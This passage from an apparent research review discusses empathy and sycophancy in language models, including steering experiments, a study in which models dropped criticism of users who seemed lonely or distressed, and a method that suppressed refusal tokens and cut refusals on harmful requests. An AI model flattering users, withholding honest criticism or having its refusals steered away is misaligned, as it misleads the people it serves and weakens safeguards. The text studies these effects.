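The three directions accounted for an average of about 3% of the change in each model. That overlap isn't negligible, since three random directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would be expected to account for only about 0.07% of a random change, but most of the change lies elsewhere.

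The 97% can't be read as the share of a persona's effect on *empathy* that lies elsewhere, because a cynical character also has different opinions, vocabulary and humour, all of which alter the activations. Ha and colleagues' results for emotional reactions alone are better evidence. The cynical persona lowered that score by up to 0.74, yet no persona changed the activations' cosine with the emotional-reactions direction by more than 0.055. Personas seem to change how sympathetic a reply sounds mostly by means other than this direction, so steering along it may not fully correct their effects. In one check on a single model, adding the direction made replies more sympathetic for three race-based personas but didn't close the gap between "black person" and "person".

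### Putting a person before the task

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for something closer to a motive, the willingness to neglect an assigned task to help someone. In one scenario, a character assigned to collect coins sees a person being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text put human wellbeing first and the other put the task first. Cadile used 35 pairs to find a direction in each of three small models and the other 15 to test those directions.

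The directions separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, even with 41 empathy-related words removed. However, the test was so small that one in twenty random directions ranked a helpful text above a task-focused one at least 86% of the time. Cadile also notes that every text scored negative, with the empathetic ones less so, which suggests that the probe may measure "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy.

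Steering gave mixed results, changing Qwen's replies as intended 65% of the time. When steered one way, the model wrote that it couldn't ignore someone in distress and would step in, and when steered the other way, it noted the harassment but carried on with its mission. Steering therefore changed the priorities the model expressed, which is closer to empathic concern than a change in tone. But the steering direction came from texts that other models had written on request, so it may only make Qwen write like a helpful character in a story.

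### Emotional steering and agreement

The Oxford experiment found that training models to be warm made them agree with more false beliefs. If warm feeling itself caused this, steering a model towards pleasant emotions should also make it agree more. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. The researchers used texts labelled with 27 emotions to derive two directions, one for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and one for arousal (how intense it is). They steered Llama-3.1-8B along each and counted how often it chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion.

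Arousal had the more consistent effect. On political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 84% with higher arousal and 61% with lower arousal. Valence had no consistent effect. On questions about language research, agreement fell from 97% to 85% with more pleasant emotion and to 91% with less pleasant emotion.

These results count against the idea that pleasant emotion always makes a model more agreeable, and they suggest that an excited tone may be riskier than a gentle one. But Sun and colleagues didn't steer towards warmth itself, which also involves friendliness towards the user. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary results from four small models that are consistent with theirs. The direction for sycophancy most closely resembled the one for extraversion and had little or no relationship with emotionality.

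Sun and colleagues' explanation relies on word associations rather than motive. Words typical of refusing ("can't", "sorry") and of complying ("sure", "here") have different emotional associations, so a change of emotional tone makes some of them more likely. In a test on harmful requests, they stopped the model from updating the probabilities of 21 such tokens as it wrote, and refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%. Doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect. This is good evidence about refusals but weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a model can agree in a multiple-choice answer without using words like "sure".

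Agreement is a crude measure of sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it agree less with correct statements. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but from layer 14 onwards the model's activations separated all three perfectly. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, but it suggests that nearly identical flattery can come from different processes inside a model.

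### When the user is lonely

Information about a user's feelings can also make a model less candid, without any steering. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) had seven models respond to the same posts in two conditions, evaluating an unnamed narrator in one and replying as if the user had written the post in the other. One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as someone who had treated people badly at college. The juror kept quiet about this and pushed for a conviction. When evaluating the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. When replying to the juror directly, it mentioned the duty to be impartial more gently, and when the prompt also included the juror's recent sadness, the model called the juror's satisfaction understandable.

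Across 200 forum posts about conflicts, the models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements when they addressed the user. Most models dropped even more when they were told the user's mood, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. The models often avoided giving a view instead of openly taking the user's side.

The design compares a model with itself, so it doesn't have to treat strangers' verdicts as the correct standard. But the evaluation prompt asked for comment on the narrator's behaviour, while the direct message contained only the post, so some criticism may be missing because nobody asked for it. The added effect of mood is stronger evidence, because only the information about the user changed. In these conversations, recognising distress made the models less likely to repeat criticism they had made of the same behaviour elsewhere.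 That could be tact, but it could also leave a lonely person with no one to tell them they are in the wrong.

### People who feel empathy and don't express it

What people feel can also differ from what they express. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, 968 people each held three short text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a relative. Language models scored the participants' messages, adding points for encouraging the person to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding, and subtracting points for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself.

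People who described themselves as more empathetic did no better, and their self-descriptions explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. After the conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judges thought only 9% had done so effectively. The researchers call this the "silent empathy effect".

Some participants got feedback from an AI coach between conversations, with each piece averaging about 120 words. Their scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for people who watched two short videos and 1.26 for people who had both. The coach tried only to teach participants what to say, not to make them feel more. Participants rarely copied its suggested phrases in full, and their messages remained much more varied than those of AI models given the same task.

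These findings depend on the scoring, which penalises unsolicited advice even though the Manchester and Durham experiments found that practical suggestions can comfort people. Separate human raters preferred the higher-scoring conversation in 73% of pairs that differed by five points, but in only 51% of pairs that differed by one point. The researchers also measured felt empathy by asking people about it, and people may exaggerate it. The person in trouble was a program, so nobody could report whether they had felt understood.

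Even with these weaknesses, the experiment gives reason to doubt that empathetic wording directly reflects feeling. Someone who cares a great deal can write a clumsy message, and a few minutes of coaching can improve it. Fluent sympathy from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of concern, although this doesn't prove that concern is absent.

### Perry and Inzlicht on empathy without feeling

Psychologists disagree about whether a lack of feeling makes a chatbot's empathy less valuable. Anat Perry, who studies empathy at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that it does in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of the Harvard Thinking podcast. She gives two main reasons. First, people want someone who actually shares their pain or joy, and a chatbot experiences nothing. Second, empathy is a "costly signal". People have limited time and emotional energy, so someone who gives you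 some of theirs is showing that you can probably count on them later.

The signalling argument has a simple mathematical form:

odds that the sender cares, after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if they care / chance of it if they don't)

Suppose a tired colleague would write you a long, kind message 60% of the time if she cared about you and 10% of the time if she didn't. If you receive one, the odds that she cares go up sixfold. But if a chatbot would write a kind message to every sad user whether or not it cared about them, receiving one doesn't change the odds that it cares.

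Perry's evidence is the label effect, in which people value identical replies more when they think a person wrote them. But changing the label from "AI" to "human" changes what readers believe about both feeling and effort, so these experiments can't show which of Perry's reasons is correct. The effort explanation also fits poorly with Wenger's study, in which participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers and still tended to choose humans.

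Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of that study, and his colleagues argue that expressed empathy can help people whatever its source. This requires only that the words themselves provide some of the benefit. The experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak supports that premise, since AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says on the podcast that people consistently felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot over a week, and that the loneliest benefited most. However, participants didn't start the next day any less lonely. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks this pattern suggests an addictive technology.

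Perry and Inzlicht disagree less than it first appears. Perry accepts that a chatbot can comfort someone who has nobody else to turn to, and Inzlicht's claim doesn't require a chatbot to offer everything a friend does. The evidence favours Inzlicht on the narrow question of whether unfelt empathy can make someone feel better for a while. Perry's argument is stronger on whether a kind message is a sign of future support, because a chatbot's sympathy doesn't show that anyone will be there later.

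Motive matters even if the only standard is the user's welfare. A single kind remark may help equally whether it comes from a disposition to please or to help, but over many conversations the two dispositions will lead to different replies. Perry mentions the friend who tells you to get out of bed, or that you did something wrong and need to apologise. Training that rewards only approval doesn't encourage a model to say either unless the user is likely to appreciate it.
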